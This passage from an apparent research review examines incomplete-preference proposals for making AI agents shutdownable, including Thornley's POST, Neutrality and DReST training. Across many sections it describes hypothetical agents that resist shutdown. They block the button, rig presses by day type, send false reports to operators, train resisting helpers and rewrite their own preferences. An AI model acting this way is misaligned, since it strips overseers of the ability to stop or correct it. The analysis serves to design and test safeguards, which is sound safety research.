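If the agent does both, it still has a 50% chance of shutting down, but it finds eight facts instead of two when it runs. Independence therefore implies that it prefers doing both to leaving the button alone. It has a gap between every other pair of plans. So three of the four plans are maximal, and the only plan the agent rules out is leaving the button alone, which is what we want it to do.

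This matters even if the button is no more or less likely to be pressed overall, because people need to decide *when* the agent shuts down. This agent shuts down on days when they want it to work and keeps working on days when they want it to stop, which makes the button useless to them.

### Does picking a plan fill a gap?

Petersen distinguishes between what an agent's preferences permit, what they require and what the agent chooses. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat. But this doesn't mean it prefers hay to water, because it could just as well have walked towards the water.

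Petersen argues that the same is true of an agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality, the rule for choosing undominated plans. When the agent knows what choices it might face, it picks one of several permitted plans and carries it out. Its later choices follow from that plan, so they do not show that its preferences have changed. If it faced the same decision again, it might pick a different plan.

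Wentworth replied that how the agent behaves after choosing is what matters for shutdown. In his view, Petersen's rule makes trammelling happen all at once, at the start, rather than preventing it. An agent might have no preference between a plan in which someone presses the shutdown button and one in which nobody does. But if it picks the second, it may then stop people from pressing the button, just like an agent that had always wanted to keep running.

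Petersen agreed that choosing arbitrarily between these plans would be bad, and that having several permitted plans is not enough to make an agent safe. But when several plans are permitted, the agent has no reason to prefer any one of them. Thornley's proposal adds further conditions to keep the agent from interfering.

Wentworth is right about what matters for safety. The research agent can choose freely among three plans, but all three interfere with the shutdown button, so that freedom does not help its operators. Petersen's argument shows that the agent can keep its gaps, but not that an agent with those gaps will allow shutdown.

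### Options that nobody foresaw

An agent cannot plan for an option it has never considered. Suppose an agent turns down an apple in favour of an orange, and then someone unexpectedly offers it the apple in exchange for the orange and ten cents. The agent has a gap between keeping the orange and taking this offer, but it must refuse, because it could have had the apple without losing ten cents. Petersen accepts that the past choice has closed a gap in this case.

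But Petersen proves a limit on how far this can go. Some preferences divide options into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two in different classes. If the agent's preferences are transitive and no chance events are involved, its choice will always stay arbitrary between at least as many options as there are classes, including the best option in each class. If surprises bring only new ways to reach the old options, no gaps close. In the abstract of a later talk, *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*, Petersen describes the result as an upper bound on how far a complete set of preferences could explain the agent's behaviour.

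The theorem does not cover the pizza example, because the toppings do not divide into classes. John and David can compare sausage with anchovy and sausage with mushroom, but not anchovy with mushroom. The theorem does cover an agent that can compare outcomes only when they have the same shutdown time. If the agent can shut down at noon, one o'clock or two o'clock, its outcomes fall into three classes. Its choice between the best outcomes in each class will remain arbitrary, however many surprises it meets.

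This is good evidence that trammelling will not turn such an agent into one that always prefers to run longer. But the research agent's problem involves chance, which the theorem does not cover, and the problem arises even though the agent never comes to prefer running to shutting down.

### Can trammelling reverse a preference?

In the discussion of *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley replies that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but cannot reverse a preference the agent already has. So if the agent already prefers not to interfere with its shutdown button, it will keep that preference even if its gaps close.

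The agent will have this preference if interfering means losing something it values and it satisfies Neutrality, which Thornley earlier called Timestep Dominance. Suppose that the research agent finds ten facts in the morning if it leaves the button alone but only nine if it interferes, and that it cannot control the button perfectly. On a rich day, the button has a 90% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone and a 10% chance if the agent interferes.

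| On a rich day | Total facts if it shuts down at noon | Total facts if it keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 18 |
| Prevent a press | 9 | 17 |

If the agent interferes, it finds one fewer fact whether or not someone presses the button. Interfering makes a press less likely, but the agent does not value that in itself, so it prefers to leave the button alone.

Thornley argues that trammelling does not threaten this preference. It could close the gap between stopping with 10 facts and running on with 17 only if the agent first faced a direct choice between those two results, with no chance of any other shutdown time. A competent agent never faces such a choice, because it always gives some probability to both stopping and running on. Thornley's later paper explains that an agent that gave a shutdown time zero probability could never change its mind, whatever evidence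 it saw.

This is a strong reply if the agent already knows what kind of day it is. It is weaker if the agent can commit itself the night before. Suppose the button works the same way on dull days: there is a 10% chance of a press if the agent leaves it alone, and a 90% chance if it tries to cause one. Now compare leaving the button alone on both kinds of day with the plan of causing a press on dull days and preventing one on rich days:

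| Chosen the night before | Chance of shutdown | Facts if it shuts down | Average facts if it keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 10 | 12.6 |
| Interfere on both kinds of day | 50% | 9 | 16.4 |

The agent still gives up one fact to interfere. But it now finds more facts on average when it keeps running, because most of the days it keeps running are rich ones. Interfering is worse if the agent shuts down and better if it keeps running, so Neutrality does not determine which plan the agent will choose. A reader made a similar point to Thornley, that what the agent loses by interfering stops trammelling from being a clear improvement but does not rule it out.

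So it matters how an agent with gaps protects itself from money pumps. A resolute agent might plan the night before to interfere with the button, and would then stick to that plan. An agent that follows Thornley's refusal rule and decides each day separately would leave the button alone once it knew what kind of day it was. This is a reason to prefer the refusal rule to resolute choice, at least for shutdown.

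Thornley's reply also depends on interference taking effort or resources. The same reader suggested some cases where it might not. An agent could tamper with its button while it has nothing else to do, a false report to its operators could take less work than a true one, or the button could break because the agent did not maintain it. Thornley thinks such cases are rare, and that designers can often make interference harder.

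### Would a complete agent be simpler?

Even if an agent can keep its gaps, it may have little reason to. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, a reader argued that an agent with gaps lacks only a simple tie-breaking rule to have complete preferences, and that adding one would turn it into an equally capable expected utility maximizer. The reader therefore doubted that an agent would keep its gaps unless its creators took care to leave out such a rule and the agent never added one itself.

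The reader also thought that different tie-breaking rules would probably lead to similar behaviour. But with shutdown, one rule could make the agent always prefer to run longer, and another could make it always prefer to stop sooner.

The simplicity argument is stronger, at least for developers who are not trying to create gaps. Thornley proposes to create them deliberately, so for him the question is whether training can do this reliably.

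A trained agent might still fill its gaps later. Thornley concedes that an agent may be indifferent to doing so, because filling a gap need not lead it to do anything it currently disprefers. Wentworth notes that in Thornley's examples, the agent never prefers to keep its gaps. A small advantage, such as saving the effort of remembering past options, might then be enough to make it fill them.

An agent that satisfies Neutrality has a reason not to fill its preference gaps in the most dangerous way, which is by coming to prefer running longer. If it did, it would later give up a fact to prevent shutdown. On a rich day, it would end up with 9 facts instead of 10 if it shut down, and 17 instead of 18 if it kept running. This is worse by its present preferences, so if it expects to face such days, it has a reason not to make the change.

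### How to detect trammelling

Wentworth and Petersen came to agree on much, including that a useful agent that does not interfere with its button must show a gap in its behaviour. It spends resources to get better results with the button pressed and better results with it unpressed, but not to change whether the button is pressed. Wentworth said that if capable agents could keep such a gap in a rich environment, this would remove the main obstacle to solving the shutdown problem. He became reasonably optimistic that this was possible, but did not think a new decision rule would guarantee it. Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it followed both Dynamic Strong Maximality and Thornley's conditions.

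Experimenters could put an agent in the research agent's position, with dull and rich days and an easy way to influence the button in either direction. In one version, the agent would learn what kind of day it was before acting. In the other, it would have to write binding instructions the night before. They would need to measure how often the button was pressed on each kind of day, because the overall rate could stay at 50% even if the agent interfered every day.

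If Wentworth's concern is justified, presses will become more common on dull days and rarer on rich ones. If Thornley is right, the agent won't change how often presses happen on either kind of day, at least when it knows which kind it is in. If the rates change only when the agent writes instructions in advance, the problem is its ability to commit itself, and designers could restrict that ability without giving up on gaps.

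Testing Petersen's bound requires a longer experiment in which the agent makes many choices and new options keep appearing. Experimenters could then check whether the agent still chooses arbitrarily between the best outcomes with different shutdown times, and whether it still does so after they slightly improve one of them. The shutdown tests of autumn 2026 could not reveal either kind of trammelling, because the models had no way to affect whether a request arrived.

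## Whether gaps prevent shutdown resistance when outcomes are uncertain

An agent with no preference between shutting down at noon and shutting down at one o'clock might still try to change the odds of each. Capable agents can rarely fix their shutdown time, so they choose between lotteries over several possible times. A gap between two sure outcomes doesn't determine how an agent will rank those lotteries. Thornley's POST-Agents Proposal therefore adds further conditions, which together imply that an agent will not resist shutdown if resisting would mean giving up something it values.

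### From trajectories to lotteries

A trajectory is a possible life of the agent. Its length is the number of steps before shutdown, so ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ has length 2. Under POST, the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

The first step extends POST to lotteries. Under the resulting condition, POSL, the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give nonzero probability to exactly the same lengths, even if the probabilities differ. For example, a lottery with a 99% chance of early shutdown and a 1% chance of late shutdown and one with those chances reversed are same-length.

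Designers could train an agent to satisfy POSL directly, but Thornley also derives it from POST and three other conditions:

- *Negative Dominance*: the agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second.
- *Acyclicity*: its preferences never form a cycle.
- *Non-Arbitrariness*: if it has any preference between lotteries that share some lengths but not all, it also has one in the clearest cases, where one gamble is very likely to turn out better than another and cannot turn out worse.

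Negative Dominance applies to lotteries that have no trajectory lengths in common. The agent has no preference between any trajectory in one lottery and any trajectory in the other, so it has no preference between the lotteries.

The argument is longer for lotteries that share only some lengths. Suppose the agent makes money and three states of the world are equally likely. To keep the example small, let "very likely" mean a probability of at least two thirds.

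| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, early | $3, early | $3, early |
| B | $2, early | $2, early | $5, late |
| C | $1, early | $4, late | $4, late |
| D | $3, late | $3, late | $3, late |
| E | $5, early | $2, late | $2, late |
| F | $4, early | $4, early | $1, late |

Gamble A gives a dollar more than B in the first two states, and the agent cannot compare their results in the third. B has the same advantage over C, C over D, D over E, E over F, and F over A. If the agent had any preference between gambles that share only some lengths, Non-Arbitrariness would require it to prefer each of these six gambles to the next, and F to A. Acyclicity rules out such a cycle, so the agent has no preference between gambles of this kind. With more states, the same argument works for any probability short of certainty.

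A competent agent gives every shutdown time a nonzero probability, so all the choices it actually faces are between same-length lotteries. POSL doesn't determine how the agent ranks those lotteries.

### Refusing to pay for a shift

The next condition is about paying to change the odds. Suppose an ice cream shop is giving away cones and spins a wheel to decide the flavour, and you have no preference between any of the flavours on the wheel. For a dollar, the server offers to bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice. Thornley thinks you would prefer to keep the dollar, whether you are indifferent between the flavours or have gaps between them.

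The general condition is called *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts* (ILPACS). If an agent has no preference between the possible results of a lottery, it prefers that lottery to any other that makes at least one of these results worse and none better, regardless of how the probabilities change, as long as every result remains possible.

POSL and ILPACS together imply Neutrality. We can divide any lottery into parts according to when shutdown happens. POSL implies that the agent has no preference between parts with different lengths, and ILPACS then implies that it won't accept worse outcomes to move probability between them. More precisely, if X and Y are same-length lotteries, and the agent weakly prefers X to Y given each possible length and strictly prefers it given at least one, then the agent reliably chooses X.

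The last step assumes that the agent never chooses a lottery if it prefers another available one. It also assumes that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is better given some shutdown time and no worse given any other. Neutrality then implies that the agent prefers to allow shutdown.

Thornley's main example is an agent that has learned to care only about paperclips and must choose between two actions.

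| | Chance of early shutdown | Total paperclips if early | Chance of late shutdown | Total paperclips if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 |

Allow has an expected total of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips, and Resist has 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist. But Allow yields one more paperclip than Resist given either early or late shutdown, so a neutral agent chooses Allow.

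This reasoning can lead people to bad decisions. In an example by the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks you for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether or not your windscreen gets broken, you would rather not have paid. You should still pay, because paying makes the windscreen much more likely to survive. Thornley replies that you should pay because you prefer losing $10 and having an intact windscreen to having a broken one. The agent has no preference between making two paperclips before a late shutdown and making one before an early shutdown.

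### Why gaps alone are not enough

An agent can have all the gaps that POST requires and still sometimes resist shutdown. We can show this with a set of expected utility functions of the kind Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok used. Each function counts the agent's paperclips and adds a number c if shutdown is early. The set contains one function for every value of c, positive, negative or zero.

When two trajectories have the same length, c makes no difference, so every function ranks them by paperclips. When one is short and the other long, functions with a high enough c rank the short one higher and functions with a low enough c rank the long one higher, so there is a gap. The agent therefore satisfies POST.

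The expected utility of Allow is 1.2 + 0.9c, and the expected utility of Resist is 1.8 + 0.1c. The difference is:

EU(Allow) − EU(Resist) = 0.8c − 0.6

| c | Allow | Resist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3 | 1.7 | −1.4 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 0.75 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The utility functions rank Allow and Resist differently, so the agent has a gap between the two options and may choose either. If it chooses at random, it will sometimes give up a paperclip to avoid shutdown.

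We could try to prevent this by keeping only the functions that favour Allow, those with c above 0.75, but the agent would then violate POST. These functions all give an early shutdown with no paperclips a higher number than a late shutdown with none, so the agent would prefer the early shutdown.

Otherwise, this agent fits the proposal. It prefers one lottery to another only if both have the same chance of early shutdown and the first has more expected paperclips. It therefore satisfies POSL. It also satisfies Negative Dominance, because a lottery with more expected paperclips must do better given at least one of the shutdown times. It violates only ILPACS, so ILPACS is the condition that keeps a POST-agent from resisting shutdown.

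Thornley gives two reasons to expect competent agents to satisfy ILPACS. First, violating it makes little sense. Suppose that on Mondays you can choose between flavours but instead spin a wheel to decide, and that on Tuesdays, when you have to spin, you bribe the server to make one flavour more likely. You would have no reason to spin on Monday if you preferred one flavour, and no reason to pay on Tuesday if you didn't. Second, training would discourage violations. A coffee-fetching agent might choose at random between two identical cups. If it instead paid a barista to make the right-hand cup more likely, it would waste its user's money.

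These arguments are strongest when the agent is indifferent. The two cups are identical, so nothing could justify the bribe. An agent with a gap can explain both its spin and its bribe, because on each day its utility functions rank different options best and it has no preference. Users also often care when an agent shuts down, so they might not consider a costly shift wasteful. ILPACS is a sensible condition to train for, but I would not count on training to produce it by default.

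### Neutrality+

Neutrality alone leaves many ordinary choices undecided. Suppose an agent makes money for its user. It can make $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later, and either way there is a 1% chance that it shuts down before the later payment. The first plan is better if the agent shuts down early, and the second is better if it shuts down late, so Neutrality doesn't determine which one the agent will choose.

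Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. For each possible shutdown time, the agent works out the lottery's expected utility given that time. It then adds up these figures, without weighting them by the probability of each time, and chooses the lottery with the highest total:

V(X) = u₁(X given length 1) + u₂(X given length 2) + …

| | If early | If late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
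| $1 now | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $3 later | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 2 |

So the agent makes the investment and still allows shutdown.

Adding these figures requires a common scale for utilities at different lengths. The agent has no preference between early and late shutdown, but it can compare mixtures of them. Consider two coin flips:

- one gives $1 with early shutdown or $0 with late shutdown;
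- the other gives $0 with early shutdown or $1 with late shutdown.

If the agent is indifferent between these flips, it values an extra dollar equally at both lengths. Designers would have to train it to choose randomly between the flips and to prefer either one if it is improved at all, because an agent that only chose randomly might have a gap instead. Thornley calls this method the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

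The derivation also needs transitivity and a weak form of independence, which applies only to indifference between lotteries with the same probabilities of each length. In the investment example, Neutrality implies that the agent prefers the $3 plan to a lottery that makes early and late shutdown equally likely and is worth 0 if shutdown is early and 2.8 if it is late. Moving 1.4 units of utility from late to early makes the lottery worth 1.4 either way. The agent is indifferent to this change because a unit counts equally at both lengths. The new lottery beats the $1 plan given either shutdown time, so by Neutrality the agent prefers the new lottery to the $1 plan. By transitivity, the agent prefers the $3 plan to the $1 plan.

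If the scale weights all shutdown times equally, one with a 1% chance counts as much as one with a 99% chance. Designers can change the weights so that, for example, a dollar counts half as much under one shutdown time as under another. The agent then acts as if the first time were half as likely as the second. But the scale stays the same whatever the agent does, so the agent behaves like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it cannot affect when it will shut down. It doesn't need to believe this, and its beliefs about shutdown can be accurate.

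Under Neutrality+, every same-length lottery has a total, so the agent can compare any two of them. Thornley points out that capable agents choose only between same-length lotteries, so they will have complete preferences over the choices they meet in deployment. A sweetening test on those choices would reveal no gaps. The gaps appear when designers offer the agents different-length lotteries in training.

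This weakens the coherence argument. Even if competition or training made an agent's preferences complete over all the choices it would ever face, the agent could still satisfy Neutrality+ and allow shutdown. The total V would be a two-directional utility function over those choices, but it is not an expected utility.

### Giving up Independence

Neutral agents violate independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which is preferred. Thornley uses three lotteries, X, Y and Z, to show this in a footnote. The table also includes two mixtures, a coin toss between X and Z and a coin toss between Y and Z.

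| Lottery | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Chance of late shutdown | Average paperclips if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 1 | 20% | 6 |
| Y | 20% | 1 | 80% | 5 |
| Z | 0% | – | 100% | 1 |
| ½X + ½Z | 40% | 1 | 60% | 1.83 |
| ½Y + ½Z | 10% | 1 | 90% | 2.78 |

X and Y are equally good if shutdown is early, and X is better if it is late, so the agent prefers X to Y. The mixtures are also equally good if shutdown is early, but the mixture with Y is better if it is late. X adds very good late outcomes to its mixture, but too few to raise the average much.

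It follows that no expected utility function can represent the agent's preferences, even in one direction. Suppose U were such a function. The agent prefers X to Y, so:

U(X) > U(Y)

It also prefers the mixture with Y to the mixture with X. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so the utility of each mixture is the average of its two parts:

½U(Y) + ½U(Z) > ½U(X) + ½U(Z)

Subtracting ½U(Z) from both sides and doubling gives U(Y) > U(X), which contradicts the first line.

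The agent therefore has no Aumann utility. A set of expected utility functions can't represent its preferences either. Every function would have to rank X at least as high as Y to represent the first preference, and Y at least as high as X to represent the second. All of them would then give X and Y equal utility, and the agent would be indifferent between them.

The total V avoids the contradiction because it isn't linear in probabilities. It gives 7 to X and 6 to Y, but 2.83 to the mixture with X and 3.78 to the mixture with Y.

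So the proposal gives up independence as well as completeness. Aumann, and later Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, dropped completeness but kept independence. An agent that satisfies their axioms can have all the gaps POST requires, but it may then also have a gap between Allow and Resist.

### Money pumps for Independence

Giving up independence exposes the agent to the money pumps for independence. Gustafsson's argument for independence assumes complete and transitive preferences, and an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ has such preferences in deployment. Because its preferences then have no gaps, the money pumps for completeness don't work on it.

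We can build a simple one from the same three lotteries. The agent gets Z if a coin lands heads, and chooses between X and Y if it lands tails. Before the toss, it prefers the plan of choosing Y, which has a total of 3.78, to the plan of choosing X, which has a total of 2.83. But it knows that after tails it will prefer X. An exploiter offers to bind it to Y in exchange for a quarter of a paperclip. This lowers the total by a quarter for each shutdown time, to 3.28, which is still above 2.83, so the agent accepts. It has given up a quarter of a paperclip for a result it could have had by choosing Y after tails.

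Thornley's concern is that the threat of such losses might lead an agent to change its preferences. If it came to prefer Y to X, it would resist shutdown whenever resisting led to Y and allowing shutdown led to X. Thornley gives several reasons to think this unlikely to cause much trouble:

- Agents will probably find it difficult and expensive to change their own preferences, and people can make it more so.
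- A neutral agent would use the cheapest method. That method would probably be easy to notice, so people could shut the agent down.
- An agent that could make the change cheaply could hardly do better than to arrange to shut itself down at once after all but the very best news.

These claims are about what will be easy or take few resources in practice, and they could fail for an agent that has access to its own training code. They are also quite different from resolute choice, Thornley's answer to the money pumps for completeness. In the coin example, a resolute agent would take Y on tails, as planned, and save its quarter of a paperclip. But if Y were the result of resisting shutdown, the agent would resist. A neutral agent that decides afresh after the toss takes X. An agent that loses a little to this pump is therefore safer with respect to shutdown than one that has learned to avoid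 it.

### Opaque sweetening

Philosophers disagree about how gaps should affect choices under risk even when no one is trying to exploit the agent. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers someone who has a gap between A and B that survives a slight improvement to either. This leads to a puzzle called opaque sweetening. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, illustrate it with two careers and a fair coin:

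| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Unsweetened | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet, plus $1 | Lawyer, plus $1 |

The sweetened gamble gives the same chance of each career as the other gamble, plus an extra dollar, so the principle of stochastic dominance implies that you should prefer it. But whichever way the coin lands, you will not prefer its outcome to the one the other gamble would have given. A rival principle, statewise maximality, therefore permits you to have no preference between the gambles.

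Hare cautiously favoured comparing options by their prospects, meaning the probabilities of their outcomes, and called this view Prospectism. Prospectism sometimes requires you to choose an option that cannot turn out better than the alternative. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* defends the view against that objection but argues that it faces a worse one.

Francis and Gustafsson favor stochastic dominance. A defender of statewise maximality might say that you can defer to your future self, who will know how the coin landed and won't prefer the sweetened result. Francis and Gustafsson reply with a choice between a bet that pays a dollar on heads and one that pays a dollar on tails. You know that your future self won't be indifferent between these bets, but you should be indifferent now. So you can't always adopt an attitude just because you know you will have it later.

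Their own argument starts by assuming that it shouldn't matter which side of a coin brings which prize, at least when one prize is better in every way. If the prizes are an apple and some poison, you should be indifferent between getting the apple on heads and getting it on tails. The same goes for an orange and the poison. Using transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which lets us ignore any state in which two gambles have the same result, they show that this must also hold for the apple and the orange. So swapping the careers in the unsweetened gamble makes no difference, and adding a dollar to each makes the gamble better.

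Thornley's agents also accept the sweetening. If we replace the two careers with an early and a late shutdown, the sweetened gamble is better given each shutdown time, so Neutrality applies. These agents can't rely on the sure-thing principle, because they violate it in the example with X, Y and Z. They accept the sweetening because they rank lotteries by their probabilities, regardless of which side of the coin brings which result.

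However, neither Allow nor Resist stochastically dominates the other. Allow would dominate only if it gave at least as high a chance as Resist of reaching each level the agent cares about. But the chance of a late shutdown with at least two paperclips is 10% under Allow and 90% under Resist.

A stronger version of statewise maximality does favour Allow. Suppose that resisting makes a difference only by postponing some shutdowns:

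| | Chance | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early shutdown either way | 10% | 1, early | 0, early |
| Early only if the agent allows it | 80% | 1, early | 2, late |
| Late shutdown either way | 10% | 3, late | 2, late |

Allow is better in the first and last rows, and the agent has no preference in the middle one. If it treats the middle row as neutral, it will prefer Allow. But Francis and Gustafsson show that this way of reasoning leads to cycles. Here are three gambles over equally likely states, where A+ is better than A and there is a gap between B and both of them:

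| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

G₁ gives a better outcome than G₂ in the first state, G₂ a better one than G₃ in the second, and G₃ a better one than G₁ in the third. Each pair has a gap in every other state. So the agent would prefer G₁ to G₂, G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁, even though all three give the same chance of each outcome. Neutrality+ also favours Allow, but it cannot produce a cycle among same-length lotteries because it assigns each of them a single total.

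### Is Negative Dominance reasonable?

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) introduced the condition that Thornley uses to extend POST to lotteries. Lederman's example is a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. The consumer would not prefer gaining four apples and losing two oranges to the status quo, nor gaining four oranges and losing two apples. A coin flip between these trades gives an average gain of one apple and one orange, and the consumer would prefer a certain gain of that size to the status quo.

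Ordinary reasoning about averages favours taking the flip. But the consumer will end up with only one of the trades and prefers neither to the status quo, so Negative Dominance implies that they don't prefer the flip. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of such outcomes. He rejects independence and shows that a theory with Negative Dominance in its place is consistent.

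Francis and Gustafsson would keep the reasoning about averages. Suppose one job offers a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. The alternative is a coin flip between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amount could reasonably prefer the first job to the flip, because it is better on average in both respects. Yet they might not prefer it to either package the flip could give them. This violates Negative Dominance, but the person's concern for money and holidays fully explains the preference.

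I find this a convincing objection to Negative Dominance as a general requirement of rationality. It is weaker against the POST-Agents Proposal, because the problem arises only when two outcomes on either side of a gap can average out to something the agent can compare. Under POSL, no mixture of early and late shutdowns is better or worse than a certain early one. The paperclip agent with a utility function for every value of c satisfies both Negative Dominance and independence, so Negative Dominance does not force neutral agents to give up independence. That conflict appears only when we add ILPACS.

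*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) also uses Negative Dominance, this time to argue against gaps themselves. It combines Negative Dominance with the principle that a lottery is better if it gives some individuals clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. With some modest further assumptions, the two principles rule out many kinds of gap in what is morally better or better for a person. But POST concerns an agent's choices between shutdown times, which needn't follow what is good for anyone, so the argument gives little reason to think that an agent satisfying POST is impossible to build.

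### When resisting costs nothing

Thornley thinks that resisting shutdown nearly always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have devoted to its goals, though he discusses several exceptions.

An agent might block shutdown by accident. Suppose an agent that makes paperclips builds its factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its shutdown button. No other plan would make more paperclips, so Neutrality gives it no reason to build elsewhere. But it isn't trying to avoid shutdown, and it would leave the button alone if the button were somewhere else. Engineers can reduce this risk by providing several independent ways to shut the agent down.

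An agent might also create other agents to help with its work, and these might resist shutdown. If it copies itself, the copies will be neutral too. To make a capable helper that is not neutral, it would probably have to train one. That would be harder to hide than copying, and the agent would then have to get the helper to do what it wants. The risk is greater if the agent can easily obtain a model that someone else has trained.

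The most difficult exception involves evidence. Suppose the agent thinks that if it resists and is still running later, this will show that it is powerful. It therefore expects to make ten paperclips at the second step in that case, instead of two:

| | Chance of late shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Total for Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Resist, many resources | 90% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
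| Resist, few resources | 10.01% | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Neutrality no longer requires the agent to choose Allow, because Allow is better if shutdown is early but resisting is better if shutdown is late. If paperclips count equally whether shutdown is early or late, Neutrality+ even makes the agent reliably prefer resisting with many resources to Allow.

Thornley's answer is in the last row. Surviving after a feeble attempt to resist is even stronger evidence of power than surviving after a serious one. An agent that resists because survival is evidence of power will therefore prefer an attempt that is almost certain to fail. The attempt in the last row increases the agent's chance of a late shutdown by only one in ten thousand.

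He expects evidence about people's intentions to matter more than evidence about the agent's own power, because he thinks agents will be less certain about the former. If the agent allows shutdown and people leave it running, this suggests that they will let it pursue its goals. Both kinds of evidence will matter less as the agent learns more, whereas resisting will always use resources. People can also give the agent more reason not to resist by training it to dislike resisting, even if the dislike is weak and patchy, or by promising not to trade with agents that resist.

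This makes deliberate and effective resistance unlikely, but the argument depends on exactly what the agent believes. An agent might think that surviving in one particular way would give it access to more computers, regardless of what surviving that way showed about its power. The late outcome would then be better because of what the agent had done, and a feeble attempt would appeal to it less. A related difficulty, which philosophers call managing the news, arises when an agent can commit itself before it learns something important.

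### Putting the shutdown instruction first

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes another way to keep an agent from resisting shutdown. The agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it learns from the person's choices. The person also tells it whether to shut down. The aim is an agent that never blocks shutdown when told to stop, never causes shutdown when told to continue, and ranks tasks the same way in both cases.

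One possible solution is to give the agent a utility bonus for obeying the instruction that is larger than anything it could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth at most 10, a bonus of 15 is enough for one task. But three tasks could be worth 30, so the agent would disobey to complete all of them. The bonus therefore has to grow with the number of tasks, which may have no limit. An infinite bonus would not work, because once the agent had obeyed, it would value good and bad tasks equally.

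Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic utility, like that of the patient who always puts safety before comfort. The agent first compares options by whether they obey an instruction to stop, and uses its tasks only to break ties. No number of tasks can then outweigh the instruction. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, meaning that some differences in value are infinitely larger than others. They violate continuity but can satisfy completeness and independence.

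| Agent | What it gives up | Choice between Allow and Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility functions for every value of c | Completeness | May choose either |
| Neutrality+ | Completeness and independence | Allow |
| Lexicographic utility | Continuity | Allow, if told to shut down |

Benavoli and colleagues use gaps to describe the person's preferences, not the agent's attitude to shutdown. If we force someone to choose between options they cannot compare, their answers may vary from one day to the next. An agent that is too confident about what the person wants will take this for irrationality and stop deferring to them. Letting people say they cannot compare two options avoids this mistake.

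Strict priority can cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that an agent with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, since any journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think an instruction to shut down is much clearer and easier to model. But an agent that gives it absolute priority might still abandon useful work to very slightly reduce the risk that its shutdown mechanism fails. A neutral agent would have no reason to do this, unless it also valued obedience for its own sake.

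The two proposals also cover different stages of the problem. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, the agent responds to an instruction that the person has already chosen, and it can't change that choice. The model therefore doesn't show that the agent would refrain from talking someone out of giving the instruction if that would let it get more done. Neutrality does cover that case, provided that the agent has to give something up to persuade the person. Benavoli and colleagues also leave for later work how to build a lexicographic utility into a real system, and how the agent would behave if it could give something up now to influence its shutdown later.

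## Whether gaps can be trained and what they cost

Neutrality can keep an agent from resisting shutdown only if developers can train agents to satisfy it, and ordinary training tends to produce agents without the necessary gaps. Thornley and several co-authors have designed a reward function that creates these gaps and tested it on simple agents and small language models.

### Why ordinary training closes gaps

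In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned the most. Researchers often model the task as a Markov decision process, in which the agent always observes its current state and its reward depends only on that state and its action.

Such a task always has a best policy that makes no random choices. In each state, the agent can compare the total reward it expects after each action and take the action with the highest. If several actions tie, it loses nothing by always taking the same one. Thornley points out that an agent that learns a best policy may therefore make the same choice every time it faces the same options. On the behavioural definition, that agent has complete preferences.

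This changes if the agent can't tell some situations apart. Suppose you call heads or tails twice and win a prize if your calls differ. Before the second call you forget the first, and you don't know which call you are making. If you always call heads or always call tails, you never win. If you decide each call by tossing a coin, you win half the time, so every best policy here is random.

### The DReST reward

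In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) use forgetting in the same way. They train agents in gridworlds, which are small grids of cells with walls, coins and a button. The agent moves one cell at a time and collects a coin by entering its cell. A run ends after a fixed number of steps, and its end represents shutdown. The agent can delay shutdown by entering the button's cell, which adds more steps.

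Their reward function is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. It works as follows:

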